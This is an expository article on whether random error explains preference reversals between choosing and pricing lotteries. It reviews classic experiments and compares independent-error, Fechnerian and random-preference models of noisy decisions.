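# Random Error as an Explanation of Preference Reversals Between Choosing and Pricing

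## Preference reversals and what an error model must explain

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one of two lotteries but puts a higher price on the other. Psychologists first reported the effect in 1971, and experimenters have reproduced it many times since, mostly with small gambles for money. It troubles economists because most theories of decision under risk assume that a person's choices and prices both follow a single ranking of lotteries. One explanation that keeps this assumption is that people do have a single ranking but report it with random error.

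### The experiment

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of lotteries to produce preference reversals. Their earlier work had suggested that people choose mainly by the odds but set prices mainly by the prize, so each pair offered one bet with good odds and one with a big prize. In one such pair, with the dollar amounts that later experimenters used, the safe bet (or P-bet) gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1. The long-shot bet (or $-bet) gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. On average, the safe bet pays $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. Participants first say which bet they would rather play. Later they see each bet on its own and name a price for it.

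That price should be the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as playing. To encourage honest pricing, many experimenters use a selling procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant states the lowest price at which she would sell the bet, and the experimenter draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives the offer; otherwise, she plays the bet. Her price determines whether she sells but not how much she receives for the bet, so overstating it risks losing an offer she would have liked, and understating it risks selling for less than the bet is worth to her.

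Now suppose she prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. She finds the long shot as good as $5, she prefers $5 to $3, and she finds $3 as good as the safe bet. If her preferences are transitive, she prefers the long shot. If she nevertheless chose the safe bet, the contradiction needs an explanation. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, considers three: her preferences may not be transitive, they may violate the independence axiom of expected utility (on which the selling procedure tacitly relies), or the way of asking may change how she evaluates the bets. An error model adds the possibility that she made a mistake in one of the two prices or in the choice.

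Every such set of three answers, leaving ties aside, falls into one of four cells.

| | Prices the safe bet higher | Prices the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the safe bet** | consistent | standard reversal |
| **Chooses the long shot** | nonstandard reversal | consistent |

In the more extreme standard reversals, called strong reversals, the person chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot above the safe bet's top prize, which is $4 in the pair above. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that this implicitly violates dominance. Suppose she prices the long shot at $5. A sure $5 pays more than the safe bet wherever the wheel lands, yet she has turned down a bet she values at $5 to play for at most $4.

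### The first results

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 173 male undergraduates made their choices and then, after about an hour of other work, named selling prices, all for imaginary stakes. The second used 49 new pairs of bets and asked 74 students, 66 of whom are included in the results, for the most they would pay to buy each bet. In the third, 14 undergraduates took part one at a time and played on a roulette wheel for winnings of between 80 cents and $8. Each made every choice and set every price three times, heard his earlier answers before the last round, and knew that only the last round would count.

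Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that people with nothing at stake had little reason to think hard. Even the roulette players had bet in points, without knowing the exact exchange rate into money until the end. They also worried that people who play out every bet grow richer, or expect to, during the session, and that this might change their attitude to risk. So Grether and Plott reused the pairs of bets from the roulette experiment, paid one group a flat $7, and let the other group play for real money, where one randomly drawn decision determined each person's payment.

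The table gives each pattern as a percentage of all choice-and-price comparisons in a treatment. The figures for Grether and Plott follow Braga's tabulation, which leaves out ties.

| Treatment | Safe bet in both tasks | Standard reversal | Nonstandard reversal | Long shot in both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 8.5 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 45.9 |
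| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices, imaginary stakes | 26.1 | 27.1 | 12.7 | 34.1 |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real stakes | 25.0 | 32.1 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| Grether and Plott, flat payment | 20.0 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 45.3 |
| Grether and Plott, real stakes | 9.9 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 55.3 |

Standard reversals outnumber nonstandard ones everywhere, by nearly fourteen to one in the first row and by about two to one in the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected buying prices to weaken the effect. Their sellers priced the long shots $3.56 above expected value on average, whereas their buyers priced them 4 cents below it. Once the prices of the two bets lie close together, they reasoned, even small fluctuations can swap the order, and nonstandard reversals become more common. That is already an argument about noise, and it comes from the two people with least sympathy for a pure noise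 account. (The comparison is not clean, since the second experiment also used different bets.)

Grether and Plott also suspected that the word "sell" leads people to overstate their prices out of a bargaining habit. They asked instead for the exact sum that would leave the person indifferent between the money and the bet, and reversals occurred at about the same rate. Collins and James (2015) observe that the phenomenon was robust to all of Grether and Plott's variations.

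### Why a single inconsistency proves little

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. Loomes and Pogrebna cite an early demonstration from 1951, in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same small gambles on up to fourteen occasions over several weeks. One gamble carried a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning an amount that varied from 5 to 16 cents. A typical participant always refused it when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. For prizes in between, he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, accepting more often as the prize rose. Such errors were well documented in risky choice generally by the time Schmidt and Hey (2004) wrote *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, but hardly anyone had examined what they contribute to preference reversals.

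A person who chooses the safe bet on Monday and prices the long shot higher on Tuesday may only be showing the same inconsistency she would show if asked to choose twice. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported some evidence against this explanation of their results. In their first experiment, participants rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safe bet and then reversed gave an average rating of 3.10, against 3.06 for those who chose it and priced consistently, so the reversers do not seem to have been choosing at random between bets they could not tell apart. However, the experiment did not measure how likely participants were to give the same answer again, which is different from how strongly they said they preferred a bet.

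Repeated responses are more informative. One of the roulette players, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, faced the pair described above, with top prizes of 400 points for the safe bet and 1,600 for the long shot. He chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 each time, and he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. His price for the long shot varied by 150 points, so there is noise in it, but it always exceeded the safe bet's top prize, and he made a strong reversal in each round.

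He is only one person, and the experimenters chose to interview him because he had reversed. When they pressed eleven of the fourteen players about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after hearing how someone could take their points by repeatedly trading the two bets with them at the prices they had stated, and two refused to change. That six changed so easily is about what one would expect if many reversals were slips, though students may also give in to an insistent professor for other reasons.

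Reversals became a problem for theory mainly because standard reversals outnumbered nonstandard ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the nonstandard kind to carelessness or a change of strategy midway. Braga argues that if carelessness produces nonstandard reversals, it must also produce standard ones, so only the standard reversals beyond what chance can produce count against stable preferences. A total that combines both kinds cannot distinguish a careless participant from a systematic one, but Braga notes that Berg and colleagues concentrated on the total of all inconsistencies in 1985, and that Harrison did not report the two kinds separately in 1994.

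### Which rate to count

The apparent size of the imbalance depends on the denominator. Grether and Plott, like most early authors, reported rates conditional on choice. They divided standard reversals by the number of times people chose the safe bet, and nonstandard reversals by the number of times people chose the long shot. An unconditional rate divides each by the total number of comparisons.

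Suppose a hundred people all truly prefer the long shot. Each has a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong bet and an independent one-in-five chance of pricing the two bets in the wrong order. On average, twenty choose the safe bet by mistake, and sixteen of those twenty price the long shot higher, which is a standard reversal. Of the eighty who choose the long shot, sixteen price the safe bet higher, which is a nonstandard reversal.

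| | Number of people | Unconditional rate | Rate conditional on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reversals | 16 | 16% | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Nonstandard reversals | 16 | 16% | 20% (16 of 80) |

The right-hand column looks like the result of a textbook preference reversal experiment, but unbiased error alone produced it. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, gives the general form. Let *g* be the probability of choosing the safe bet and *h* the probability of pricing it higher, with the two independent and the same for everyone. The standard rate conditional on choice is then *g*(1 − *h*)/*g*, or 1 − *h*, and the nonstandard rate is (1 − *g*)*h*/(1 − *g*), or *h*. If people seldom price the safe bet higher, the standard rate is therefore much higher than the nonstandard rate, whatever the value of *g*. Real data do not quite fit this simple version. It implies that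 the two conditional rates add up to 1, but Braga finds that in most studies they add up to between 0.7 and 0.9. That shortfall is unsurprising if some people truly prefer the safe bet and others the long shot, and a large gap between the conditional rates can still arise from error alone.

The unconditional rate of standard reversals minus that of nonstandard reversals always equals *g* − *h*, where *g* is now the observed share of people who choose the safe bet and *h* the observed share who price it higher. Both shares include the people who favor the safe bet in both tasks, so subtracting cancels them and leaves the difference between the two reversal rates. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people chose the safe bet in 51.0% of choices and priced it higher in 11.6% of comparisons, a difference of 39.4 percentage points.

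Grether and Plott's best-known finding, that real money made preference reversals stronger, depends on how reversals are measured. In Braga's tabulation, the standard rate conditional on choice rises from 59.2% to 72.6% with real money. But the unconditional standard rate falls slightly, from 29.0% to 26.4%, while the unconditional nonstandard rate rises from 5.7% to 8.4%. The conditional rate rose because people with money at stake chose the safe bet less often (36.3% of choices instead of 49.0%), which shrank the denominator. The gap between the two unconditional rates narrowed from 23.3 points to 18.0, which is still large, so reversals persist with incentives on either measure.

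The same thing happened to Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982), who had participants do the whole experiment twice and reported no significant effect of experience. By Braga's recalculation, the rate of standard reversals conditional on choice fell only from 54.2% to 47.5%, but the unconditional rate fell from 32.5% to 18.2%.

Conditional rates, which divide by choices, are reasonable if one already believes that choices reveal what people want and that the problem lies in pricing, but they are a poor way to find out whether it does. An unconditional gap between *g* and *h* does not refute every error model, because mistakes that are more frequent in one task than in the other can make *g* and *h* differ without any change of preference.

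### Core preference and noise

An account of reversals as error therefore needs two parts. The first is a core preference, a stable ranking or utility underlying the answers, which might follow expected utility or some other theory. The second is a stochastic specification, which describes how randomness enters the answers. The same core preference can be combined with very different specifications. Suppose two people have the same slight preference for the long shot. One might give the wrong answer one time in ten, regardless of how close the two bets are in value. The other might err almost half the time when the bets are close in value and almost never when they are far apart. An experimenter would see different numbers of reversals from them.

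To explain reversals, an error model must also cover prices, which is harder. Unlike a choice, which can be wrong in only one way, a price can be off by any amount, and whether two prices are in the wrong order depends on both errors and the gap between the true values. Braga points out that the leading models of random choice in the 1990s covered only choices. Most experimenters had simply looked at how asymmetric the reversals were and how far apart the prices were, and judged that chance could not explain the results. Braga objects that this amounts to testing a stochastic model without specifying one.

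An error model has to produce many standard reversals and few nonstandard ones from a single core preference. It also has to allow for prices as far out of line as the roulette player's, round after round. The simplest proposal is that people make independent mistakes in choosing and in pricing, each at its own fixed rate. General models of random choice instead tie the chance of an inconsistent answer to the difference in value between the options, or let the preference itself vary from one answer to the next. A third approach makes the noise depend on the lottery, so that prices can err further upward for a long shot, which has a wide range of prizes. By contrast, Lichtenstein and Slovic hold that choosing and pricing are different response modes, which lead people to weigh odds and prizes differently. On their view, part of the discrepancy would remain however many answers one averaged.

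## Independent mistakes in choosing and in pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the error explanation in the same 1971 article that reported the effect. Their "null model" assumes that each person truly prefers one bet in the pair, the same one in both tasks, but may misreport that preference in either. The model has three parameters: the share *p* of people who truly prefer the safe bet, the probability *r* of choosing the wrong bet, and the probability *s* of pricing the two bets in the wrong order. The mistakes are independent, so someone who errs in choosing is no more likely than anyone else to err in pricing.

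The article gave no reason why the error rates should be constant. For choices, Braga's reason is that people occasionally misunderstand the task or lose concentration, and pick at random. Half of these picks are right by chance, so an *r* of 10% means that 20% of choices are random, and *r* cannot exceed 50%. A constant *s* is harder to justify, since *s* covers only errors in the order of the prices, not how far off each price is.

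A person reverses if she makes exactly one mistake. Two mistakes cancel, and she looks like a consistent admirer of the wrong bet. The four cells therefore have these probabilities:

| | Prices the safe bet higher | Prices the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the safe bet** | (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)*p* + *rs*(1 − *p*) | (1 − *r*)*sp* + *r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) |
| **Chooses the long shot** | *r*(1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *r*)*s*(1 − *p*) | *rsp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) |

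Some standard reversals come from people who prefer the safe bet and choose it, but then price the long shot higher by mistake. The rest come from people who prefer the long shot, choose the safe bet by mistake, and price the bets correctly.

### When error produces an imbalance

Adding the two kinds of reversal gives *r* + *s* − 2*rs*. Since *p* has dropped out, the total number of reversals carries information about how much error there is and none about what people prefer. Subtracting the nonstandard rate from the standard rate gives

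*p*[(1 − *r*)*s* − *r*(1 − *s*)] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *r*)*s*].

The first bracket simplifies to *s* − *r* and the second to *r* − *s*, so the difference is

standard − nonstandard = (2*p* − 1)(*s* − *r*).

If the error rates are equal, standard and nonstandard reversals are equally common, whichever bet people prefer. A person who prefers the safe bet makes a standard reversal when she errs only in pricing and a nonstandard one when she errs only in choosing, and these are equally likely when *r* = *s*. For a person who prefers the long shot, the two errors have the opposite effects, so the two kinds of reversal are again equally likely. They are also equally common if *p* is one half, even with very unequal error rates, because the surplus of standard reversals in one half of the population offsets the surplus of nonstandard reversals in the other. One kind can therefore be more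 common only if the error rates differ and more people prefer one bet than the other.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the safe bet, 10% of choices are wrong, and 30% of price rankings are wrong. Standard reversals then make up 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 21% of comparisons, and nonstandard ones 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 13%. The gap of 8 points, which equals (2 × 0.7 − 1)(0.3 − 0.1), arises even though nobody's preference changes with the task and neither task has a built-in bias toward either bet.

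That example assumes that pricing is the harder task, which is a natural guess. But the product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if most people prefer the long shot and mistakes are more common in choosing than in pricing. Nearly all the fits to real data fall into this second case.

### What the model rules out

Let *g* again be the share of people who choose the safe bet and *h* the share who price it higher. Summing across the rows and down the columns of the table gives

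*g* − ½ = (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*r*) and *h* − ½ = (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*s*).

If both error rates are below one half, error can shrink a majority but not reverse it, so *g* and *h* lie on the same side of one half as *p*, and the majority must favor the same bet in choices and in prices. In all three of the 1971 experiments, however, a majority chose the safe bet (51.0%, 53.2% and 57.1%), while only 11.6%, 38.8% and 29.8% priced it above the long shot. Sampling error could easily turn a true 49% into the observed 51.0%, but the other two majorities are harder to explain this way.

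The two equations also imply that the task with the more even split has the higher error rate, because error pulls the observed split toward 50/50. In most preference reversal data, choices divide fairly evenly while prices heavily favor the long shot, so the model can fit these data only if people make more errors in choosing than in pricing.

If most people truly prefer the long shot, relatively many of those who price the safe bet higher do so by mistake. The model also requires, then, that their choices contradict their prices at least as often as the choices of those who price the long shot higher. Grether and Plott's flat-payment group favored the long shot in both tasks but did not meet this requirement. Of those who priced the safe bet higher, 22% reversed, against 39% of those who priced the long shot higher. In their real-money group, the figures were 46% and 32%, as the model requires.

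This analysis assumes that *s* is the same whichever bet a person prefers, but Braga gives an example in which it isn't. Suppose an inattentive participant prices a safe bet (a 97% chance of £8) and a long shot (a 31% chance of £32), and for each bet she is equally likely to name any price between zero and that bet's prize. She will price the long shot higher 87.5% of the time, which is an error if she truly prefers the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot, she misorders the prices only 12.5% of the time. With errors like these, a majority could choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher. Braga considers such random pricing rare, expects most pricing errors to be smaller and more symmetric, and keeps a single *s* when fitting the model.

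### The 1971 rejection and Braga's refit

The four cells add up to one, so an experiment yields three independent proportions, enough to solve for three unknowns. Call the cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the top row and then the bottom row. Both error rates cancel from the ratio

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)].

Lichtenstein and Slovic obtained values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for *p*(1 − *p*) in their three experiments. No share *p* can produce these values, because the maximum is 0.25, but sampling error could push an estimate over that limit. They judged the three values close to 0.25, which corresponds to *p* = 0.5, and tested the model with that *p*. Standard and nonstandard reversals should then be equally common. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, rejected equality in every experiment at the 1% level, with statistics of 338, 167 and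 15.6. They concluded that unreliable answers could not be the only cause of reversals.

Braga objects that they had tested only the hypothesis that *p* is one half, the one value at which the model cannot produce an imbalance, whatever the error rates. A test for imbalance was therefore bound to go against the model. The three values were also not as close to 0.25 as they looked. If they had fallen short of 0.25 by the same amounts, the true *p* would have differed from one half by 0.21, 0.26 and 0.14.

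The remedy is to let all three parameters take their best-fitting values, but fitting three parameters to three independent proportions leaves no degrees of freedom for an ordinary test. Braga reasons that fixing one parameter in advance could not have improved the fit and would have allowed the usual chi-squared test with one degree of freedom. A model that fails that test even with all three parameters free can therefore be safely rejected, but passing it is very weak evidence for the model.

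Braga applied the procedure to the 1971 data and to an experiment run with Chris Starmer in 2001. In that experiment, participants bid to sell each lottery in five successive auctions and made their choices after all the auctions. One group used a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder sells at the second-lowest bid. The other used a second-to-last-price auction, in which everyone who bids below the second-highest bid sells at that price. In the table, the shares for the auctions come from the fifth bids.

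| Data | Choose safe bet | Price safe bet higher | *p* | *r* | *s* | Does the model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 51.0% | 11.6% | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0 | No |
| 1971, buying prices, imaginary stakes | 53.2% | 38.8% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0 | No |
| 1971, selling prices, real stakes | 57.1% | 29.8% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0 | No |
| Second-price auction | 58.6% | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Exactly |
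| Second-to-last-price auction | 54.7% | 27.9% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0 | Only with very high *r* |

(Braga prints the two error rates for the second-price auction the other way round, but the counts imply the values given here.)

Lichtenstein and Slovic reached the right conclusion about their data with a bad test. The chi-squared statistics are 19.8, 5.4 and 6.7, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 5.4 is probably far too low, because Braga computed it for 444 comparisons, whereas 66 people judging 49 pairs make 3,234. Using the larger number would raise the statistic to about 39. However, the tests treat several judgments by one person as independent observations, which overstates their precision.

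The best-fitting values for the first experiment are stronger evidence against the model than the test statistic. They describe a population in which 88% prefer the long shot, nobody ever ranks two prices wrongly, and choices are wrong 46% of the time, which on the lapse interpretation means 92% of choices are random. It would be odd to describe this population as having stable preferences and a little noise, even if the model fit perfectly. With these values the model comes within about two percentage points of every cell, but it predicts roughly 5% nonstandard reversals where the experiment found 3%, and with 1,038 comparisons that difference is enough to reject it.

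Reversals in the second-price auction were balanced, with 16 standard and 15 nonstandard among 87 comparisons, and the model reproduces them with moderate error in both tasks. The other auction had 30 standard and 7 nonstandard reversals among 86 comparisons. With all parameters free, the test does not quite reject the model for this auction (p = 0.106), but the fit requires an error rate of 43% in choices. Braga calls that implausible and repeats the test with this error rate, *r*, capped at one third, which still allows two thirds of choices to be random. The test then rejects the model (p = 0.011).

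Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) tested whether repeated markets erode anomalies, controlling for factors that earlier studies had neglected. The gap between buying and selling prices decayed, but preference reversal did not. The balance in the second-price auction may therefore result more from that auction's rules than from people's practice in a market.

### The case for error when money is at stake

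The most forceful defense of the model comes from Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*. They reanalyzed decades of replications and argued that researchers had wrongly focused on the total reversal rate. Real payments barely lower that rate, which is why Grether and Plott's experiments persuaded so many people that incentives do not matter. But payments do bring the overall pattern of choices closer to the pattern of prices. Where the payment scheme rewarded honest answers, they found that a model of stable preferences with error "fits the data as well as any model possibly could".

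Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) present the pooled figures and new experiments in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*. They call stable preferences reported with random error "noisy maximization" and test for it with the same two-error-rate model. Because paying people by results also means playing out the bets, they added a group whose bets were played but who received only a flat fee, and compared it with a group whose bets were never played.

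| Data | Comparisons | Choose safe bet | Price safe bet higher | *p* | *r* | *s* | Does the model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, payment not tied to bets | 4,644 | 52.4% | 31.8% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0 | No |
| Earlier studies, truth-revealing payment | 3,185 | 41.1% | 28.4% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Exactly |
| Grether and Plott, real stakes | 262 | 36.3% | 18.3% | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 | Exactly |
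| New experiment, bets never played | 134 | 67.2% | 39.6% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 | No |
| New experiment, bets played for no money | 141 | 60.3% | 49.6% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 | Not rejected |

In the pooled data, paying people lowers standard reversals from about 31% of comparisons to 24% and raises nonstandard ones from about 10% to 12%. Choices change more than prices do. Without payment, a slight majority chooses the safe bet while a large majority prices the long shot higher. With payment, most people choose the long shot and most price it higher. The requirement about the minority side is also met, since 41% of those who price the safe bet higher reverse, compared with 34% of those who price the long shot higher. Without payment, the figures are 32% and 45%. Playing the bets without payment has a similar but weaker effect, and the authors suggest that people use the outcomes to keep score.

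I think their best evidence, stronger than any of the fits above, is a case where the theory correctly predicts something unusual. In their own 2003 experiment, participants earned points that determined their chance of winning a prize, and the conversion from points to chances gave an expected utility maximizer a known attitude to risk. In one pair, the safe bet gave 9 points with probability 35/36 and otherwise 2, and the long shot gave 27 points with probability 11/36 and otherwise 1. Under the risk-averse conversion, the safe bet is worth 8.71 points and the long shot 4.09. Under the risk-seeking conversion, the safe bet is worth 8.86 points and the long shot 17.33.

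When participants were paid under the risk-averse conversion, only 16% of comparisons were reversals. Participants' prices contradicted 11% of their choices of the safe bet and 80% of their few choices of the long shot, which were presumably mistakes. Under the risk-seeking conversion, about 28% of comparisons were nonstandard reversals and 10% were standard ones, the opposite of the usual imbalance. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, in which pricing draws attention to the big prize, gives no reason to expect this pattern. It is expected if people strongly prefer the long shot and make independent mistakes, more often in pricing than in choosing. Berg and colleagues estimate error rates of 32% for pricing and 14% for choosing.

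The result is good evidence that random error can be the main cause of reversals when one bet is clearly worth more than the other. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference reversals, where the two bets have nearly the same expected value and people's own attitudes to risk affect their answers.

### How much an exact fit proves

For ordinary bets, the argument rests mainly on the exact fits, and Braga's warning fully applies to them. A model with three free parameters will match three independent proportions exactly whenever the solution falls within the permitted range. As Berg and colleagues say, no other model could fit better, but any other model with three suitable parameters could fit equally well. They have established that the paid data fall inside the range and the unpaid data fall outside it. This finding about incentives removes the easiest argument against random error.

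The independent-error model does not fit every paid experiment well. Braga rejects it for the 1971 roulette players, who played for money, although that test rests on only 84 comparisons and Grether and Plott distrusted the payment scheme. The second-to-last-price auction also gives bidders a reason to state what a lottery is worth to them, but the model fits those data only if choices are nearly random. Pooling can hide such cases because it assigns the same *p*, *r* and *s* to studies with different bets and participants.

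The fitted values are a bigger problem. In the pooled paid data, 76% of people truly prefer the long shot, choices are wrong 33% of the time, and price rankings are wrong only 9% of the time. About 94% of the standard reversals then come from people who wanted the long shot and chose the safe bet by mistake. The 33% error rate in choosing, *r*, is almost exactly the cap that Braga had described as implausibly high. Berg and colleagues answer that reversals remain common because people have no strong preference between the bets. But weak preferences should make the prices hard to rank as well, and the fitted error rate for those rankings is only 9%. In the group that played for no money, the estimated error rates are zero in choosing and 39% in pricing. That group is small and its estimates are imprecise, but it is hard to see why paying people should make them so much worse at choosing and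 so much better at pricing.

A systematic tendency to overprice long shots would also produce a low *s*. If nearly everyone overprices the long shot, it will usually get the higher price, and in the model this regularity looks like a widespread preference for the long shot, accurately reported. The four cells cannot distinguish that bias from true preference, or show whether a third of choices really are mistakes. If they are, a person who faces the same pair twice should choose differently the second time 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 44% of the time, which an experimenter can check by asking again.

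## Fechnerian errors, random preferences and trembles

A fixed error rate in choosing is the crudest of three stochastic specifications that economists took up in the 1990s.

### Three accounts of an inconsistent choice

Two of the specifications appeared in separate papers in the November 1994 issue of *Econometrica*. Both papers tested which theory of risky choice fits best, which required an assumption about noise.

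In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Harless and Camerer (1994), like Lichtenstein and Slovic, assumed that people choose the option they like less with a fixed probability *r*. Economists call this kind of error a tremble. Someone who prefers the safe bet chooses it with probability 1 − *r*, whether she prefers it by a cent or by ten dollars.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, treated the error as a miscalculation. Let *D* be the value of the safe bet to a person minus the value of the long shot. She chooses the safe bet if *D* + *ε* > 0, where *ε* is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Her probability of choosing it is then

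Pr(safe bet) = Φ(*D*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the bets are equally good, she chooses each half the time. If the safe bet is better by one standard deviation of the noise, she chooses it 84% of the time, and if it is better by two, 98%. Economists call this Fechnerian error, after Gustav Fechner, who studied noisy perception in the nineteenth century.

Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, developed the third specification, random preference. A person has a whole collection of preference orderings. For each decision she draws one of them at random and follows it without error, so she may be cautious in one answer and bold in the next. If *f* is the probability distribution over her orderings, then

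Pr(safe bet) = *f*(orderings that rank the safe bet higher) + ½ *f*(orderings that rank the bets equally).

The three specifications make very different predictions when one lottery dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had people answer the same questions twice. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) report in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* that the 92 participants changed their choice 18.4% of the time in 40 pairs without dominance, but chose the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 cases (1.4%) in five pairs with dominance.

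A constant tremble large enough to produce 18.4% switching would make about 10% of all choices wrong, including those where one lottery dominates the other. Fechnerian error also predicts too many violations of dominance, because most of the dominant lotteries were only slightly better in expected value. Random preference predicts no violations, since every ordering in the collection ranks the dominant lottery higher, and an occasional tremble can account for the 13 that were observed. According to Braga, a later econometric analysis of the same data also found that random preference with a small tremble fit best.

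That does not make it the right description of everybody. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, refitted the 1994 data on 80 people, who had each faced 100 pairs twice, several days apart. They fitted each of nine theories of risky choice with a constant tremble and again with Fechnerian noise. For two of the first four people, all nine theories fit better with the tremble than any of them did with Fechnerian noise. For a third, Fechnerian versions took eight of the top nine places. They did not test random preference.

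### Why prices need a further assumption

The two error models describe choices between two options, but setting a price means choosing among many. Under the selling procedure, each possible asking price is a different compound gamble, made up of the random offers the seller would accept and the bet itself. A bet with a top prize of £8 has 801 possible prices in whole pence.

The tremble model doesn't specify which of the 800 wrong prices a person names when she errs. Lichtenstein and Slovic avoided this problem by assigning a separate error rate to the order of the two prices.

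Fechnerian error has a similar gap. A person might find her price through a chain of pairwise choices, but independent errors can lead her to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. These choices identify no best option unless the modeler adds a rule, for instance that she never reconsiders an option she has rejected. It would be simpler to add noise directly to the price.

Random preference needs neither remedy, as long as each ordering is transitive. A single drawn ordering ranks every possible price, and under expected utility the best price is the bet's certainty equivalent according to that ordering.

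### Prices with constant Fechnerian noise

Suppose a person's true certainty equivalent for the safe bet exceeds that for the long shot by *d*, which is negative if she prefers the long shot. Measuring the noise in her choices in money, she chooses the safe bet with probability *g* = Φ(*d*/*σ*). When she prices a bet, she states its true certainty equivalent plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*. The two pricing errors are independent and equally variable, so the difference between the two stated prices has mean *d* and variance *τ*² + *τ*² = 2*τ*². She therefore prices the safe bet higher with probability

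*h* = Φ(*d*/(*τ*√2)).

Both *g* and *h* are above one half if she prefers the safe bet and below it if she prefers the long shot, so anyone who usually chooses the safe bet must also usually price it higher. Her rate of standard reversals exceeds her rate of nonstandard ones by *g* − *h*. If her price rankings are noisier than her choices, this difference is positive when she prefers the safe bet and negative when she prefers the long shot.

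The size of the gap depends on how *τ* compares with *σ*. In the version that Loomes and colleagues describe, each lottery's value has its own noise, so choosing between two lotteries means comparing two noisy values, just as comparing their prices does. Then *σ* = *τ*√2, *g* equals *h*, and the two kinds of reversal are equally common for everyone.

Blavatskyy (2011), in *Stronger Utility*, links the two tasks differently, by setting the probability that a person's stated certainty equivalent is at most $3 equal to the probability that she would choose a sure $3 over the bet. If utility is linear in money, this makes *τ* equal to *σ*. A choice between the bets then contains one error, while a comparison of their prices contains two. Blavatskyy shows that there is still no imbalance if the two bets are equally good. For unequal bets, the formulas above allow a gap of at most 8.3 percentage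 points, reached when *d* is about 1.18*σ*. This limit applies to every individual, so it also applies to any mixture of people. The smallest gap in the 1970s experiments was 14.4 points, in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with buying prices.

A larger imbalance is possible if pricing is far noisier than choosing. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe bet by 20 cents and 40% prefer the long shot by $3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cents in choices and $1 in each price. About 59% of choices then favor the safe bet, but it gets the higher price in only 34% of comparisons. Standard reversals make up 26% of comparisons and nonstandard ones just over 1%, because the noise in prices often reverses a 20-cent preference but rarely a $3 one.

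This closely resembles a real preference reversal experiment. But under these assumptions, fewer than 3% of choices would change if the experimenter asked again, whereas Loomes and colleagues note that rates of 15–30% are not uncommon. Constant noise can produce the imbalance, but this example assumes that people choose much more consistently than they usually do.

### One draw for a choice, two for the prices

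Braga extends random preference to pricing by treating the pricing of two bets as two separate decisions. A person draws an ordering for each price, whereas she evaluates both bets with the same ordering when she chooses between them.

Take Braga's example of someone with two equally likely orderings. Under the first, the safe bet is worth £1 and the long shot £2; under the second, they are worth £3 and £4. She never chooses the safe bet, because both orderings rank the long shot higher. Her prices can come out in four ways, each with probability one quarter:

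| | Long shot priced under the first ordering, £2 | Long shot priced under the second ordering, £4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe bet priced under the first ordering, £1** | long shot higher | long shot higher |
| **Safe bet priced under the second ordering, £3** | safe bet higher | long shot higher |

So *g* is 0 and *h* is 0.25. She makes a nonstandard reversal a quarter of the time, even though she follows one of her preferences exactly in every answer.

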